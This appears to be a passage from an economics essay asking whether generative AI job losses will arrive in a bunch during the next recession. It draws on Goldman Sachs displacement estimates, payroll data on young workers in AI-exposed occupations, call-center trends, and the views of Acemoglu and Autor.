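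A year later, their colleague Joseph Briggs estimated the size of the effect by measuring how past technology-driven productivity gains had affected employment and scaling the result up. Assuming that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15%, he found that up to 9% of US workers could lose their current jobs during the transition, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The table uses the estimates for a 1% productivity gain given by Zhao in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese summary of the note.

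| | For each 1% rise in productivity | For a 15% rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers displaced from their jobs | 0.5 to 0.6% | 7.5 to 9% |
| Further drag from slower hiring | about 0.2% | about 3% |
| Temporary rise in unemployment | 0.3 to 0.4 points | 4.5 to 6 points, if all at once |

The last entry is simple multiplication, and Briggs does not forecast anything like it. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, he said the displacement would take about ten years and raise unemployment by less than a percentage point in any one year. He expected new jobs to absorb the displaced workers eventually. The loss of 9% of jobs might be hard to see in the unemployment rate if it were spread over a decade. But if it happened during a two-year slump, it could be as bad as a severe recession, on top of the recession already under way.

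Briggs found signs of such bunching in earlier data. When national unemployment was already rising, each 1% gain in productivity raised the unemployment rate by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 points. He also studied 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, among them photo processors, file clerks, typists and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by an extra 4% for each point that the unemployment rate rose. In a recession that added four points to unemployment, the loss would be about 40% instead of 25%.

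These estimates support a milder claim than the fourth premise. The disrupted occupations shrank a great deal on average, and even a severe recession would add a smaller decline than that. Some of the extra 4% probably had nothing to do with new technology, since clerical jobs tend to suffer more than others in any recession. Almost all 25 occupations are routine, with insurance underwriters the main exception, so the sample offers little direct evidence about professionals.

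Briggs also cites the stepwise decline in routine jobs, but his version differs from Jaimovich and Siu's. As Lichtenberg describes the chart, the share of Americans in routine jobs fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine employment per adult did recover after the early 1980s and was roughly flat until the end of that decade. The chart may show routine jobs as a share of all employment, which was already falling in the 1980s.

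### Are firms holding back layoffs?

In *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't* (Labor Matters, 2026), the labor economist Gad Levanon gives several reasons to expect firms to wait for a recession before making job cuts that technology already allows. Layoffs damage morale and reputation, and the people who leave take their knowledge of the business with them. No firm wants to be the first to announce mass cuts while the economy is growing. A recession makes the cuts more urgent and easier to justify. Levanon also notes that office and administrative jobs fell by more than 2 million during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, with much smaller losses in between. This pattern suggests that firms do wait, but a steady decline combined with an ordinary business cycle would look similar.

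Layoffs in 2026 were low, as the premise implies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and that by early November new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027, and it expects AI to have its larger impact in the years after that.

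Layoffs would also be low if AI had made few people redundant in the first place. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compared workers by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed fifth. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks AI shrinks the core of a job while adding checking and supervision. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, rejected the job-loss story on similar grounds in August 2025, saying people still had to give AI systems context and verify their output. His objection to the third premise depends on how much help AI systems still need.

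The political writer Richard Hanania has another explanation for the calm. He thinks managers keep people whose work AI could do because they like having staff to boss around, want someone to share the blame, or would feel bad about firing anyone. He sees this as a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy soon. But a firm might cut these workers when money runs short, which is close to what Gopinath expects.

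Firms can also shrink without laying anyone off, which is a more serious problem for the premise. In the earlier example, software leaves an office with enough work for seven of its ten clerks. If one clerk a year quits or retires and the office hires no replacement, it has seven clerks after three years. If a recession comes in the fourth year, the office has no redundant clerks to dismiss.

Something like this seems to be happening. Briggs said in June that AI was reducing employment growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, mainly in fields such as tech, management consulting and graphic design. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes companies that cut staff without a recession. They cut back in 2023 after hiring too many people, then streamlined and automated to cope with fewer staff, and by 2025 were counting on AI to let them trim further.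 *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, although only about 1,200 of those came in October 2026.

Briggs's historical data suggest that slower hiring may not be enough to complete the adjustment. The rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25 disrupted occupations, by an average of 3.8 points a year. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. If AI follows that pattern, most of the adjustment is still to come.

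It may also simply be early. Zhao reports that only 23% of American establishments use AI in any of their regular work, and firms can't hold back layoffs that AI hasn't yet made possible. Neil Thompson of MIT, on the same podcast as Briggs, expected adoption to lag well behind what AI can do, because firms have to give the systems the right information and the result has to be worth the cost. So firms are probably keeping on few workers they no longer need today. That number will grow if adoption makes workers unnecessary faster than they leave.

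A recession might also slow AI adoption. Johnson (2026) argues in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* that firms will probably spend less on AI when demand drops. Graetz and Michaels similarly find that the use of information technology rises and falls with the business cycle. This argument is a good reply to Tasci, who argues that firms reorganize around AI during the recession itself. It is a weaker reply to Gopinath, who argues that firms buy the technology in good years and only have to lay off workers once the recession comes.

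## Whether the pattern carries over from routine work to generative AI

People who warn about the next recession assume that generative AI can do to professional jobs what computers did to clerical ones. The two technologies work differently, so the history of routine jobs may not apply to programmers and analysts.

### Rules and examples

Before a computer could take over a task, someone had to write down the steps. This is easy for payroll, which involves multiplying the hours by the wage, adding half as much again for overtime, and subtracting the tax. But people who are good at calming an angry customer can't fully explain how they do it, so the steps are hard to write down.

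Developers of generative AI train a model on a vast collection of text, code or images instead of writing down the steps it should follow. They adjust the model until it can produce similar material. A model trained on enough replies to angry customers can write a good one without being given rules for tact.

Dimitris Papanikolaou, a finance professor at Northwestern University, said on the Brookings podcast *What jobs will be most affected by AI?* (2025) that AI may manage tasks too complicated for simple instructions if there is enough data to train it on. He doubted that AI could do an airline pilot's job unless developers generated a great deal of data and simulations of pilots at work. His co-author Lawrence Schmidt of MIT added that language models are fairly good at the know-how people have accumulated online but are occasionally far off, so the ability to tell when they are wrong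 is valuable.

Generative AI can do part of the work of programmers and financial analysts, whom Jaimovich and Siu count as non-routine, and of secretaries and data entry keyers, whom they count as routine. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked a representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they use generative AI for. Use was highest among managers and professionals, especially in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual tasks.

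METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long human testers took to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's original data, this time doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer. They found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

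Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error if a computer can check the answers, which is easier for programming than for management. Jaimovich and Siu put programming and management in the same group, but AI may affect them very differently.

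### Has professional employment stopped growing?

Routine jobs stopped recovering after recessions only once their long-run trend had turned downward. Non-routine cognitive jobs, by contrast, rose 59 log points per capita (about 80%) from 1967 to 2017 in Jaimovich and Siu's data, or 1.2 log points a year. At that rate, a recession that removed 2% of these jobs would set them back by less than two years. For professional jobs to follow the same pattern as clerical jobs, AI would have to reduce their growth by more than 1.2 log points a year, enough to turn it negative.

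Some figures suggest that job losses are reaching white-collar work. Irwin and Brown (2026), citing a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic path. But the study counts only about 32 million jobs as white-collar, whereas more than 70 million Americans work in non-routine cognitive occupations. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

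Broader data suggest a slowdown instead. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Both figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample leaves out firms that closed. Employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before, according to SIEPR, and over the past year job postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations.

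So the trend has probably not turned yet, but that is limited reassurance. In 1989, an economist with Jaimovich and Siu's data on routine employment would also have had little reason to expect the next recession to be different from earlier ones.

The pattern applies most directly to clerical work. Sales and office jobs were shrinking long before ChatGPT, and AI can now do many of the clerical tasks that earlier software could not. A recession that permanently removed clerical jobs would continue the existing trend.

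### Job losses without a recession

If AI is already reducing employment while the economy grows, its effects are not following the stepwise course of routine jobs.

The best evidence that the pattern is carrying over to generative AI comes from the same payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from November 2022 to June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

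An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a 16% relative decline after controlling for firm-wide changes. The newer figure uses a different method, by which the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since.

Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Generative AI is trained on written material, which fits the finding that young workers lost ground in occupations built on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge acquired through practice.

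Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, doubt that AI is the cause. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), they point out that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations but under 2% in the least exposed. Vacancies for junior and senior staff also fell roughly in parallel.

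They add that a narrow age group shrinks quickly whenever hiring stops. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Even with no layoffs, its 22-to-25 group loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them. The older groups stay the same size.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. The widening alone doesn't rule out interest rates as the cause. If firms had cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth in 2022 and kept it at that level, the number of young workers would have kept falling for four years as smaller cohorts replaced larger ones. But anyone who attributes the gap to interest rates would still have to explain why hiring in exposed occupations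 stayed low for so long.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom most likely started the decline, with AI adding to it. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, when the models were much better and more firms used them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

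Call centers are a clearer case, because AI can do most of what their front-line staff do. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The decline has been gradual. Of 70 quarterly headcount readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

The decline isn't uniform. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that better translation makes it easier to trade labor between countries. AI could therefore move some call center work to countries with lower wages while reducing the total amount of it.

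According to a Korean news story by 이 (2026), *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*, an August 2026 Goldman Sachs report also found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States.

Defenders of the recession argument can answer that slow hiring is only the first stage, and that firms will wait for a slump to dismiss experienced staff. The absence of a gap among experienced workers is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with AI not yet being able to replace them. Employment data from an expansion can't distinguish between the two.

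### Tasks, jobs and actual use

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts, although American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, communicate the results and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a 2026 book, *Messy Jobs*, that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that one person has to do together.

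Measures of AI exposure don't capture this, and they are imperfect even as guides to who uses AI. When Bick and colleagues compared several of these measures with their survey, the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores implied, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills. People used AI in a wide range of occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers did.

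Shallow use of AI helps explain why its effects are small today, but it is weaker evidence that they will stay small. Many people could also lose their jobs without their occupation disappearing. If AI took over 40% of radiologists' work and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 40% fewer radiologists. An aging population has helped prevent this by raising demand for scans, but demand may not grow in the same way for other professions.

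Partial automation may also not last. The economist William Kerr, in a comment published with *Technology and Labor Markets* by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), describes a warehouse in which machines do everything except one last step. The owner has an unusually strong reason to automate that step, because a building without workers can have a different layout or location. And as AI completes longer tasks, it may take over whole bundles of work that once needed a person to coordinate them.

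### Two centuries of patents

Liu and colleagues tried to measure when automation shrinks an occupation. They used a language model to list the tasks of each American occupation in every decade from 1850, and compared these lists with the text of patents to see which tasks new technology could do. Occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average later lost employment relative to others. The loss was smaller if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to workers shifting their time to the rest.

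Christina Patterson, another commentator on the study, offers the less comforting explanation that occupations may have survived because the technology affected only minor tasks. Telephone operators spent most of their time connecting calls, so they had little left to do once automatic exchanges took over that task. If she is right, a profession is safe only as long as AI does not take over its central task.

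For most of the twentieth century, technology favored educated, well-paid and female-dominated occupations. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to technology tended to grow before computers and shrink from the 1960s, probably because software replaced routine cognitive work. Liu and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse the long trend. They assume that AI can fully take on cognitive tasks that need less than a year of training, and half take on those that need one to five years. They also assume that its cost falls by 14% a year, as the cost of computers did. The table shows the resulting change in demand over the next decade, in percent per year relative to middle-wage occupations.

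| | Main assumptions | With a common AI exposure score instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |

Even here, clerical and technical jobs do worse than managerial and professional ones. Non-routine cognitive employment used to grow by 1.2 points a year, and the declines for managers and professionals are smaller than that, which suggests slower growth rather than a reversal. The comparison is loose because the model covers only relative demand, so the table would look the same if AI reduced demand for every occupation. The model also leaves out new tasks, which have been a large source of work in the past.

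Papanikolaou calls the forecast a series of "what ifs", and Kerr doubts that anyone can do much better. Kerr writes that an observer in the mid-2000s might have foreseen that smartphones would handle payments and navigation, but hardly that their largest effect on work would be ride-sharing. He adds that companies are combining AI with robotics, which could expose manual jobs to automation again and undermine any prediction based on cognitive tasks alone.

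AI's effects by age also differ from those of earlier technologies. Liu and colleagues find that in earlier waves, the oldest workers in an exposed occupation lost the most because their skills went out of date. So far, young workers have lost the most from AI. Either experience protects workers from AI in a way it did not from earlier technologies, or older workers' losses are still to come.

Brookings, in a review of the research, objects more generally that AI is changing so fast that even solid findings about today's models may soon be obsolete. But it allows that the transition might resemble past ones even if AI's eventual effect does not. That is the best defense of applying Jaimovich and Siu's work to AI, because their finding concerns when employers shed jobs they no longer need, and employers' reasons for waiting may be much the same whether the job is filing or financial analysis.

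### Acemoglu and Autor on generative AI

Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller effects than the banks do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He reasoned that AI could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in that time, and he expected smaller savings in tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Applied to a gain that small, Briggs's method would predict that AI displaces well under 1% of workers instead of up to 9%, too few to make a recession noticeably worse.

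Acemoglu's caution about tasks without a clear measure of success agrees with METR's results on judgment. The 5% figure holds up less well. He took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and models have improved a great deal since.

David Autor worries more about what work will pay than about whether there will be enough of it. In the Issues in Science and Technology podcast *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, he said that nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, and that the United States is running out of workers, not jobs. He worries that AI will make people's expertise less valuable. A taxi driver's knowledge of a city's streets was once worth a lot, but now a phone can supply it. A translator who loses her job will probably find another, but not one that pays as well.

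Autor and Neil Thompson have argued that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. If it takes the simple tasks, the job demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. More people can do the job if the machine takes the expert tasks, and pay falls. Employment could then hold up through a recession while workers still lost a great deal, and a head count like Jaimovich and Siu's would not show that loss.

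Autor thinks the speed of change matters most, because people seldom switch to a very different profession in mid-career. Competition from China eliminated more than a million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and the damage to the affected towns lasted. Clerical work lost millions of jobs over a few decades but drew much less notice, because the offices were spread around the country. He expects AI's effects to be geographically spread out in the same way, but thinks they could arrive quickly. To soften them he favors wage insurance, which the Obama administration tried for workers who had lost their jobs to trade. It paid people who took a lower-paid job half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a limit, for as long as two years. Autor says it got people back to work sooner and more than paid for itself.
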